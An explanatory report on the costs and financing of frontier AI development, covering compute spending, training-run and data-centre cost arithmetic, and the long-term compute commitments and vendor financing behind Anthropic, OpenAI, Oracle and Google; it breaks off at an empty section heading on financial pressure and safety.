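# The capital intensity of frontier AI and what it means for safety and governance

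## What a frontier model costs and why the cost has risen

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A handful of companies, known as frontier labs, develop them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The work is capital-intensive because, before a lab can sell anything, someone has to pay for buildings full of specialised chips, the equipment that powers and cools them, and the research that produces a working model. These costs have grown very fast. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026). OpenAI's spending has roughly tripled each year.

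Spending on this scale matters to AI safety, the effort to keep powerful AI systems from causing serious harm, and to AI governance, the rules and institutions that constrain the companies building them. Some observers fear that pressure to earn the money back makes labs less cautious. Others hold that commercial success lets labs afford to be cautious. Still others think governments could oversee the industry because it needs enormous sites and scarce chips, which make it hard to hide. All these arguments depend on facts about cost, particularly how much a lab could save by slowing down.

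### Why labs keep buying compute

Compute means both computing capacity and the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Labs buy more of it because models have improved fairly predictably as developers used more. Our World in Data, a publisher of statistics on long-run trends, attributes much of the recent improvement in AI to scaling alone, meaning more computing power, larger datasets and bigger models. Scaling laws are the measured relationships between scale and performance. A lab can train a series of small models, plot how their errors fall as size and data grow, and extend the line to guess how a much larger model will perform before paying to train it.

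Gains in capability have demanded exponential increases in computing power, as Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) note in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, and this makes the business expensive. To get another improvement as large as the last, a lab has to multiply its compute, because adding the same amount as before would bring smaller and smaller gains.

Each calculation is getting cheaper, but usage has grown faster than prices have fallen, so total spending keeps climbing, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, studied 500 AI supercomputers and found that the number of chips in leading systems grew 1.6 times a year, as did the performance of each chip, according to ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*. Together, these increases give about 2.6 times more computing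 power a year, with half of the growth coming from better chips and half from buying more of them. The largest single sites have grown even faster since 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months and the record for computing capacity every seven.

OpenAI's growth is the clearest to trace of any single company's, because it has disclosed its computing capacity in units of electrical power. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into the equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and finds that OpenAI's computing power rose roughly seventeenfold over the two years.

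### Where the compute goes

Popular accounts divide a lab's compute into training and inference, which is the running of a finished model to answer users or carry out tasks. That division leaves out the largest item at several labs, which is experiments. Researchers test ideas at small scale, generate synthetic data (training material that another model writes), rehearse big runs to find out what breaks, and train models that never reach the public. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives the economic logic. Untested ideas are worth little and idle chips test nothing, so a lab has to buy research labour and compute together. Tadepalli borrows a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

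software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Under this formula, a lab that quadruples its research labour but not its compute makes progress only about 2.1 times as fast. To go four times as fast, it has to quadruple both. The exponents are rough, but Tadepalli's conclusion does not depend on them, and the relationship helps explain why labs whose AI systems now do much of the research work want more chips rather than fewer.

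The final training run, the long computation that produces a released model, accounted for a small part of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute that year, of which about $500 million went to the final runs for released models. Epoch AI reached the $500 million figure by estimating the training cost of each model OpenAI released from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, excluding the experimental "derisking runs" that came before.

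The compute needed for inference grows with the number of customers and how much each one uses the model. Inference took roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, up from a smaller share the year before. Anthropic has leaned further towards research. Epoch AI estimates from press reports of the company's finances that it spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. In October 2026 Anthropic published an S-1, the filing American companies make before selling shares to the public, which reported that it spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of this went to research and development, and an estimated less than a third to serving customers. Outsiders rarely get such figures. Anthropic has since proposed, in *Measurements for understanding the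 pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that compute allocation should be one of three things the public can track.

Labs also pay for capacity that they do not yet need. The largest data centres now go from empty land to operation in under two years, which is very fast for construction, but demand for a popular model grows faster. A lab that waits for customers before ordering capacity will have to turn them away. Part of each year's spending therefore goes on leases and power contracts for later years. Spending that looks excessive for today's usage may be based on a forecast of usage two years out, which could be wrong.

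### The price of a training run

The arithmetic of a single run is simple:

cost = number of chips × hours × cost per chip-hour

If a developer does not reveal how many chips it used, outsiders can estimate the chip-hours by dividing the total number of operations in the training run by the number one chip performs in an hour. Nvidia's H800, for example, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, but no chip sustains its peak because it spends time waiting for data and for other chips. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach between 15 and 35 per cent of their peak in the main phase of training. At 30 per cent, a run of 10^26 operations on H800s needs about 94 million chip-hours, or 78 days on 50,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $187 million, or twice that if utilisation is 15 per cent.

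The cost per chip-hour is the hard part to estimate, and there is more than one reasonable way to do it. Cottier and colleagues used two methods for the final training run. The first uses the price at which cloud companies rent out chips. The second amortises the purchase price of chips, servers and network equipment, charging the run only for the value the hardware loses during it, and then adds the cost of electricity. Because better chips keep appearing, they assumed that a one-year-old chip is worth about 72 per cent of what it cost. On that assumption, a 90-day run uses up roughly 8 per cent of the value of new hardware.

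The estimates cover models that were among the ten most compute-intensive at their release, with 41 included in the purchase-price method. The amortised cost of the final training run had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 2.0 to 2.9. Rental prices gave nearly the same growth, 2.5 times a year, but costs about twice as high on average. The agreement on growth is reassuring, but a single figure for one model is less reliable, since a published "training cost" can halve or double depending on the method.

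In the purchase-price estimates, AI chips made up 44 per cent of the cost on average, the rest of the server 29 per cent, the network linking the servers 17 per cent, and energy 9 per cent. A more laborious method, used only for GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B, also counted experiments and research staff. In these estimates, staff costs, including equity, made up 29 to 49 per cent of the total, hardware 47 to 64 per cent, and energy 2 to 6 per cent.

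Reasonable estimates of the cost of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, differ widely depending on what is included. The final training run cost about $40 million in amortised hardware and energy. Including experiments raises the hardware figure to about $90 million. Buying the machines outright would have cost about $800 million. The lowest figure is the cost of what the run used up, while the highest is closer to what a newcomer would have had to raise before starting. None of these figures includes the data-centre building or the cost of acquiring training data.

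Cottier and colleagues expected the largest run to pass $1 billion by the start of 2027 if the trend held. The evidence for the past trend is solid, but the final run has since become a poorer guide to what a lab spends. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it was getting more from post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Yet Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, so the smaller final run did not mean that costs were falling.

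Final training runs also take a small share of research compute spending at developers other than OpenAI. Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their research compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of their released models from the published details and found that final runs took about 23 per cent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12 per cent at Z.ai, against 10 per cent at OpenAI. Three companies are a small sample and the estimates have wide error bars. However, the companies differ in country, business model and size (OpenAI's research compute bill was more than twenty times that of either), and the final run's share was well below half at all three. A headline training cost therefore leaves out most research compute, as well as all spending on staff, inference and spare capacity.

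### What a gigawatt costs each year

As spending moved from single training runs to whole fleets of machines, the industry began to measure capacity in gigawatts. One gigawatt would supply about 800,000 average American homes. Estimates of the cost of building a one-gigawatt AI data centre vary widely. Epoch AI uses a figure of $44 billion, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for land, the building, construction labour, and electrical and cooling equipment. In November 2025, the brokerage Bernstein estimated $35 billion and Nvidia $50–60 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein thought Nvidia's figure probably assumed later, more expensive chips. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that the manufacturer Foxconn estimates up to $47 billion for data centres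 built on Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems.

Depreciation turns a construction cost into a yearly cost by spreading an asset's price over its expected useful life. If the computing hardware in Epoch AI's $44 billion site lasts five years and the rest lasts twenty, the hardware costs $30 billion ÷ 5, or $6 billion a year, and the rest costs $14 billion ÷ 20, or $0.7 billion a year.

For electricity, Epoch AI assumes a price of $83.40 per megawatt-hour, machines that draw 71 per cent of their maximum power on average, and a further 14 per cent for cooling and other overheads. Over the 8,760 hours of a year the site uses about 7.1 million megawatt-hours, which cost $0.6 billion. The whole comes to about $7.3 billion a year before interest, maintenance, staff and taxes. Changing one input at a time gives the following:

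| Case | Hardware | Buildings and other equipment | Electricity | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware lasts 5 years | $6.0bn | $0.7bn | $0.6bn | $7.3bn |
| Hardware lasts 3 years | $10.0bn | $0.7bn | $0.6bn | $11.3bn |
| Hardware lasts 7 years | $4.3bn | $0.7bn | $0.6bn | $5.6bn |
| 5 years, electricity at double the price | $6.0bn | $0.7bn | $1.2bn | $7.9bn |
| 5 years, electricity free | $6.0bn | $0.7bn | $0 | $6.7bn |

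Shortening the chips' life by two years adds $4 billion a year to the cost. Electricity prices would have to rise almost eightfold, to around $650 per megawatt-hour, to add as much. Epoch AI's fuller model also includes maintenance, labour, taxes and investors' expected return. Its central estimate is about $8.5 billion a year, rising to $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and falling to $7 billion if it lasts seven. Foxconn expects a much larger power bill for a Vera Rubin site, $1.3 billion a year, but still puts hardware depreciation at six times that.

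Power still matters. It is cheap relative to the chips, but it can be slow to arrive, and chips lose value while they sit idle. On the figures above, leaving finished hardware without a grid connection for a month wastes half a billion dollars, as much as ten months of electricity costs. A developer facing that delay would pay well over the usual rate to get power sooner.

Nobody can say with much confidence how long a chip lasts, partly because it can either fail physically or become obsolete. Cottier and colleagues left failures out of their depreciation rate because the effect seemed small compared with the progress of newer chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* assumes a lifespan of only three years, arguing that data-centre chips often last no longer. Epoch AI based its own lifespans on estimates for AI hardware and on the accounts of large cloud companies,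 which show how those companies spread the cost but are only indirect evidence of how long the hardware will earn money. A chip's useful life also depends on demand. In April 2026 Axios judged that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, and in such a market an old chip can still be rented out. If demand weakened, the same chip might not earn enough to cover its electricity, which would end its useful life even if it still worked.

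How long chips last also affects the price of a training run. Bernstein's figures of $5.9 million per rack and $35 billion per gigawatt imply about 5,900 racks per gigawatt, or some 427,000 chips at 72 per rack. If those chips run around the clock, an annual cost of $7.3 billion works out to a little under $2 per chip-hour, and $11.3 billion to about $3. Writing the hardware off over three years instead of five therefore makes the same training run about 50% more expensive.

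### Fixed costs and the advantage of size

In the five-year case, hardware and buildings account for $6.7 billion of the $7.3 billion yearly bill, and this cost is fixed, meaning it stays the same however much the site is used. Running the site at half its normal load would save at most half the electricity, about $0.3 billion, or 4 per cent of the bill, so each hour of useful work would cost nearly twice as much. Owners of AI data centres therefore have a strong reason to keep every chip busy, even if they must cut prices, since almost any revenue above the cost of power is better than none.

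Model development is a fixed cost of another sort. Once a lab has trained a model, serving one more customer requires more inference and no more research. The average cost per customer is

(development cost ÷ number of customers) + inference cost per customer

A lab that spends $5 billion on research compute spends $50 per user if it has 100 million users, but only $5 if it has a billion. This economy of scale shows in the few accounts that have become public. In 2025, Anthropic spent about $0.91 on research compute for each dollar of revenue. MiniMax spent about $2.70 per dollar in the first nine months of that year, and Z.ai about $6.80 in the first six, by Epoch AI's figures, although both spent far less than Anthropic in total.

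Revenue growth can quickly lower the ratio of compute expense to revenue. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $2.3 billion, about twice its revenue of $1.2 billion. A year later, the expense had nearly quadrupled to $8.9 billion, but revenue had grown to $16.3 billion, so the expense was 55% of revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the exact figures.

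Large developers also have less obvious advantages. Anthropic spent years building software that assigns work to chips from four designers across several cloud providers, as Forlini (2026) describes in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. The software lowers costs and makes the company less dependent on any one supplier. A small developer would have to pay for much the same engineering but spread the cost over far fewer chips. Epoch AI points out that labs with little compute also struggle to run experiments, train larger models and serve many users. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's lab 1.0 million and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Joining this group would clearly be expensive, although the estimates for Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta are especially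 uncertain.

If most research money goes on finding out what works, followers can save much of it by learning from the leaders. They can read papers, pick up rumours or train their own models on the outputs of a better one, a practice called distillation. Anthropic says MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its model Claude for this purpose. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should therefore devote a larger share of their research compute to final runs. MiniMax's share of 23 per cent fits that prediction but Z.ai's does not, so the evidence is inconclusive. The Chinese developer DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute, which suggests that catching up can cost far less than leading. However, a follower still needs the chips to serve a billion people, and it has to wait for the next model to copy.

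Leading labs cannot build one model and keep earning from it indefinitely. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models six months old or less, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). Development costs do not vary with the number of customers, but labs must pay them again every few months. A lab that skipped a round would be selling an older model, the kind most of its customers had until then been quick to abandon. This feature of the cost structure bears most directly on caution, because delay costs a lab money even when the finished model is safe and profitable.

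Labs that rent data centres still have fixed costs. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Renting by the hour would be a variable cost, but a contract for a set amount of capacity over several years is a fixed one. Anthropic has committed to spend between $542 billion and $567 billion on future compute and infrastructure. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts those obligations with the freedom of Anthropic's customers to leave at any time.

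## Who pays for the data centres and on what terms

When a lab rents its data centres, another company must pay to build them. Most of that money passes first through the hyperscalers, companies that own very large cloud data centres, mainly Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle. They use profits from older businesses, share sales and borrowing to pay builders, power companies and chip designers such as Nvidia and Broadcom. Labs pay their rent with revenue from customers and money from investors. Several of those investors are themselves hyperscalers or chip designers, so some of the money they invest comes back to them as payment for computing capacity or chips.

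### What the hyperscalers spend

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. In October 2026, Amazon expected to spend about $220 billion on capex that year, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined total at $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion in their January guidance. Even these companies depend partly on data centres owned by others. Microsoft had just lowered its figure by $5 billion because other firms were late in delivering capacity it had arranged to rent.

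The market research firm TrendForce counts nine companies, adding Oracle and the Chinese firms ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. It expects them to spend $957 billion in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025, and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Both counts include much more than spending on frontier AI. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, Amazon's cloud division made up only about two-thirds of the company's capex.

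Quarterly totals also vary with whether they include finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases on credit. Fitzgerald's third-quarter figure of $78.7 billion for Amazon includes them, but Amazon's $220 billion forecast covers only cash spending. Google reported capital spending of $51.4 billion for the quarter, and Meta reported $34.9 billion.

Free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capex, shows whether a company can pay for its building out of its current business. Google's was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter, although a European fine and a build-up of chip systems for sale contributed to that. Amazon's and Meta's were also negative. By Fitzgerald's count, the four companies' combined free cash flow over twelve months had fallen by 70 per cent in a year. A company with negative free cash flow can draw on savings for a while, but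 if it keeps spending more than it brings in, it must eventually turn to lenders or shareholders.

### How a compute commitment works

A compute commitment is a contract to buy or lease computing capacity in future years, with much of the price owed whether or not the lab uses the capacity. The lab promises to spend at least a certain sum over a set period, which helps the supplier justify building the capacity and makes it easier to borrow the money to do so. The lab starts paying as the supplier delivers each block of capacity. If the lab spends less than the minimum, it pays the difference, known as a true-up. For example, a lab that promised $10 billion and used $7 billion worth of computing would still owe $3 billion.

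Anthropic's prospectus gives unusual detail about such contracts. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) sets out the minimum amounts Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft after an amendment of 2 November. The figure for the SpaceX contract comes from Forlini, and the contract's exit clause comes from SpaceX's prospectus, which Willison (2026) quotes.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Terms |
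|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | At least $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic pays any shortfall and can cancel only for a serious breach that Amazon fails to put right |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic can cancel for breach, or cancel any block that Microsoft has not delivered |
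| SpaceX | Up to $120.5bn | May 2026 to 2029 | Either side can end the original May agreements on 90 days' notice |

Under these terms, the supplier carries the risk of building late, since it earns nothing until the capacity is ready, and the lab carries the risk that its customers want less than it expected. The SpaceX agreements of May 2026 split the risk of weak demand differently. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end the agreements with three months' notice. Anthropic can therefore stop paying if demand falls short, but it could also lose the capacity when it needs it.

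This difference affects the headline totals. Kahn reports that Anthropic had pledged at least $389.9 billion to these four suppliers, but the October version of the contracts adds up to that figure only if the full $120.5 billion for SpaceX is included. If the later SpaceX deals kept the 90-day clause, Anthropic could choose not to spend nearly a third of what it had supposedly committed.

Suppliers report signed contracts of this kind as backlog, meaning revenue they expect but have not yet earned. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum makes up about 19 per cent of the roughly $578 billion backlog at Amazon's cloud division. Investors often cite backlog as evidence that demand will justify the building work. It is good evidence of what customers have promised, but suppliers will receive the money only if those customers can pay.

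### Anthropic's fixed bills and its customers' freedom to leave

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $8.9 billion on compute. Kahn attributes $2.4 billion of the compute spending to serving customers, which leaves about $6.5 billion for research and everything else. Kahn also puts research computing at $9.7 billion, but that is more than total compute spending, so it probably includes other research costs, such as pay.

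The obligations for later years are far larger. Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud commitments in the October prospectus, and up to about $750 billion including chip leases. The amendment of 2 November put purchase commitments and leases at a combined $895.4 billion, and by 10 November the total had reached $900.9 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). Only part of the increase came from new deals. The prospectus used several overlapping measures and at first left the overall total blank (Global Data Center Hub, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, 2026), so early reports added up different sets of contracts.

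Anthropic must pay about $70.7 billion of this total in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, a cumulative $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. The first year's payments average $17.7 billion a quarter, slightly more than Anthropic's revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the average rises to about $29 billion a quarter. The company therefore has to keep growing just to meet contracts it has already signed.

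Anthropic's customers have made no comparable commitment, and many can leave at short notice. Usage-based fees brought in 79 per cent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and at the end of September customers had committed by contract to only $13.8 billion of future spending, according to Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*. That is less than one quarter's sales. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue, so revenue could fall noticeably if one or two of them left or spent less. Anthropic has begun offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending, which would shift some of the risk to them.

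Anthropic ran short of computing capacity in the third quarter and spent $5.0 billion on short-term contracts, which cost much more than comparable multi-year ones. This expense helped turn an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The loss also included a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations, without which the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

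If the quarter's revenue had been a third lower, the $9.9 billion compute bill would have taken 87 cents of each dollar of revenue instead of 58. The figure would have been only about 43 cents if Anthropic could have dropped all its short-term contracts at once. As Anthropic replaces short-term rentals with multi-year contracts, which cost less per hour of computing, it will become cheaper to run at full capacity but less able to cut spending when revenue falls.

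For now Anthropic has plenty of cash. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Operations had brought in more cash than they used in 2026, so investors' money was largely untouched. In November the company raised a record $81.3 billion in its stock market listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The remaining cash and the listing proceeds together are about three times the first year's obligations. A brief fall in demand would therefore hurt shareholders well before it threatened suppliers. A fall that lasted into 2028 or 2029, when the bills are larger, would be much more dangerous.

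Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company allowed for errors in its demand forecasts by planning to meet its obligations even in a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile. Its minimum purchase commitments rose from $54.6 billion at the end of that month to about $265.6 billion by June 2026. Revenue also grew enormously, so the company may still be able to meet its obligations in such a scenario, but outsiders cannot check this without seeing the forecasts.

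### OpenAI and the $300 billion Oracle contract

OpenAI has depended more heavily on investors. In 2025 it spent $34 billion against revenue of $13 billion, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. Close to half of that spending went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute, as Cape Fear Advisors note in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, so on these figures OpenAI paid Microsoft more than it earned in revenue.

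In February 2026 OpenAI told investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. A company presentation from July put the cost at about $856 billion, 43 per cent more, as Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Some of the increase may come from a change of definition, because the July figure covered infrastructure as well as computing power.

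In the same presentation, OpenAI projected that it would burn $278 billion in cash (negative free cash flow) from 2026 to 2030, down from the roughly $305 billion it had expected in May. Planned spending could rise while the projected burn fell because partners pay for much of the construction and OpenAI repays them later through rent. OpenAI's free cash flow includes the rent only when it is paid and excludes the partners' spending. The projection assumes that revenue will grow from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, or roughly 77 per cent a year.

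More recently, The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported that OpenAI was on course to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80 per cent above an earlier estimate, and another $40 billion in 2027. If the five-year total from July still holds, OpenAI would burn about $193 billion more from 2028 to 2030. These figures come from leaked documents and unnamed people, so they deserve less confidence than Anthropic's, which appear in a filing with legal penalties for false statements.

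One of OpenAI's largest commitments is a contract with Oracle worth about $300 billion. Oracle has to build much of the capacity before OpenAI pays for it, and has borrowed heavily to do so. Oracle owed $125.3 billion at the end of August 2026, according to *甲骨文为AI扩张筹资200亿美元，股价却跌近9%* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that drew on Reuters reporting.

In early November Oracle raised another $20 billion, half from new shares and half from bonds. It sold the shares at $116 each, 11.2 per cent below the previous close, and agreed to pay bondholders between 7 and 8.65 per cent a year, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026). The bonds fall due between 2029 and 2046. Existing shareholders now own a smaller part of the company, and Oracle owes bondholders roughly $700–865 million a year in interest whatever OpenAI does. Oracle's share price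 fell on the news, and Hess took this as a sign of growing unease about hyperscalers' debts in *Oracle to sell US$20 billion in stocks and bonds as concerns grow* (2026).

The $7.3 billion yearly cost calculated earlier for a one-gigawatt site excludes interest. If the owner borrowed 80 per cent of the $44 billion construction cost at 8 per cent, interest would add about $2.8 billion in the first year, raising the annual cost by nearly 40 per cent.

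On 20 November Oracle announced that it had secured all the money it needed to fulfil the OpenAI contract, including financing from its own suppliers. It expects positive free cash flow in the second half of the financial year ending in May 2028, and more than $30 billion the following year (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). The funding addresses the risk that Oracle runs out of money before it finishes building, but not the risk that OpenAI cannot pay the rent. Oracle could then look for other tenants, but a fall in demand large enough to stop OpenAI paying would probably leave few of them. Oracle's shareholders would take the first losses, and its bondholders would lose money only if the company could no longer meet its debts.

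### Borrowing against a lease

Separate companies do much of the borrowing, so it does not appear on a lab's or hyperscaler's own accounts. A developer can set up a company, called a data-centre debt vehicle, that owns a site and borrows against it. A lab or hyperscaler signs a long lease before construction starts. The developer and other owners put in part of the money, and lenders supply the rest because they expect the rent to cover interest and repayments. Once the site opens, the tenant pays rent to the vehicle, which pays its lenders, and the owners keep what is left. The lenders usually have a claim on the site and the lease, but not on the developer's other property.

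A project's leverage, the share of its funding that is debt, affects how owners and lenders split the losses when a tenant fails. Suppose a site costs $10 billion, with $2 billion from owners and $8 billion from lenders. If the tenant stops paying and the site is then worth $7 billion, the owners lose their whole $2 billion and the lenders lose $1 billion. If each had put in $5 billion, the owners would lose $3 billion and the lenders nothing. More debt lets owners build more with the same money, but it also means that a smaller fall in the site's value is enough to cause lenders a loss.

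Meta uses a similar structure for projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. Fitzgerald reports that Meta has agreed to supply 20 per cent of the money, about $8.2 billion, and will rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Outside investors provide the remaining $32.8 billion, so Meta avoids most of the cost during construction but then pays rent for years.

Anthropic relies much more on other companies' balance sheets. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes a strategy of securing buildings early and delaying the larger investment in chips, so that it can fill each site with whatever hardware is available when the building is ready. Global Data Center Hub argues that a tenant's promise to pay enables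 the owners to finance this construction. Lenders to a developer are therefore judging Anthropic's future even if they never lend to Anthropic itself.

Anthropic's chip leases through Broadcom last five years, but some of its power and data-centre contracts have initial terms of 20 years, with payments that rise annually. These longer contracts include take-or-pay terms, under which Anthropic pays for capacity even if it takes none. Anthropic also pays the full cost of fuel for some gas-fired plants, with no cap. These terms make a new power plant much easier to finance, because its owner can count on a buyer whatever happens to gas prices.

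A lender that repossesses chips can sell or rent them elsewhere, though probably for less if many labs are cutting back. A gas plant built beside one campus has fewer possible buyers, so its lenders depend on Anthropic staying solvent for two decades, through perhaps four generations of chips.

### Suppliers that lend, invest and guarantee

Vendor financing is credit, investment or a guarantee from a supplier that helps a customer buy its products. In the simplest case, a chip company delivers hardware now and accepts payment over several years. The customer gets the chips without raising all the cash up front, and the supplier makes a sale it might otherwise have lost. But if demand falls, the supplier may lose both new orders and payment for chips it has already delivered.

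Anthropic's plan to set up its own data centres involves financing of this sort. Its partners find the land, power and buildings, and Anthropic leases the computing equipment for five years at a total rent of $125.2 billion before interest. Forlini reports that Broadcom may provide $42 billion in financing, Google $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion. Broadcom has an interest in the plan because, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, it is to design and supply about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's TPU chips for Anthropic between 2027 and 2031.

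Suppliers also buy shares in labs. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026, including $15 billion from hyperscalers, of which $5 billion came from Amazon, according to GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund and an Anthropic investor. The memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix invested too. Anthropic's strategic business partners mostly hold non-voting shares, according to the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Any influence suppliers have therefore comes mainly through contracts and control of scarce capacity. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also Anthropic's customers and competitors, and Anthropic warns investors that these companies could put their own computing needs first.

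Critics call these arrangements circular because a supplier's investment can come back to it as revenue. If a chip company invests $5 billion in a lab that spends it all on the company's chips, the company reports $5 billion of sales even though no outside customer has bought anything. Many such deals would make demand for AI look stronger than it is.

How much this distorts the picture depends on the lab's other income. Amazon's $5 billion investment would cover less than six months of Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon, which average $11 billion a year. Anthropic also took in $33 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so only a small share of what it paid suppliers came from investors. The criticism applies more strongly to OpenAI in 2025, when revenue covered only 38 per cent of its spending and investors or lenders had to supply the rest.

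A supplier can help a lab borrow by guaranteeing its loan, which means promising to pay the lender if the lab cannot. The lender charges less interest because it can rely on the supplier's credit, which is usually better than the lab's. The supplier puts up no cash at the start and pays only if the lab defaults, after which it tries to recover what it can.

In July 2026 Nvidia was in talks to guarantee a $250 billion loan for a ten-gigawatt OpenAI campus in Ohio, according to press reports summarised in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026). The loan would cover OpenAI's lease and some construction costs but none of the chips, which could take the total above $500 billion. Nvidia was also considering financing $350 billion of chip purchases by OpenAI. The developer is SB Energy, part of the Japanese investment group SoftBank,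 and OpenAI has invested $500 million in it. OpenAI would therefore rent the campus from a company it partly owns, and its most likely chip supplier would guarantee the loan.

A guarantee that lowered the interest rate by one percentage point would save OpenAI $2.5 billion a year on the full loan. The danger for Nvidia is that OpenAI would be most likely to default when demand for AI was weak, and Nvidia's own sales would then be falling too. Bankers call this wrong-way risk, because the guarantor becomes less able to pay as it becomes more likely to have to. The guarantee would still make the lenders safer, but much less so than one from a company whose profits did not depend on AI.

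### Google's advantage and its limits

Google DeepMind can avoid most of these arrangements because it belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, which has a very profitable advertising business. It trains and runs its models on Google's chips in Google's data centres, and no outside landlord or lender can cut it off for missing a payment. If demand for its models fell short of expectations, Alphabet's shareholders would bear the loss through lower profits and write-downs on equipment. Alphabet's managers could reduce the lab's budget, but they could also support it through several bad years.

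Google does not pay for everything out of current income, however. It announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out in 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). By the end of September it had also made $924 billion of future purchase commitments and had $152 billion of leases that had not started and other obligations. The purchase commitments alone slightly exceed Anthropic's entire $900.9 billion, although they include energy and inventory as well as computing capacity. Google has a much larger and older business to pay for them.

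Google supplies Anthropic, invests in it and helps to finance its equipment, while also competing with it. If Anthropic failed to pay, Google would lose a customer worth at least $121.3 billion and be left with a large number of idle chips. It could use many of them for its own lab. Oracle has no frontier lab, so it would not have that option if OpenAI stopped paying.

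## The view that financial pressure weakens safety

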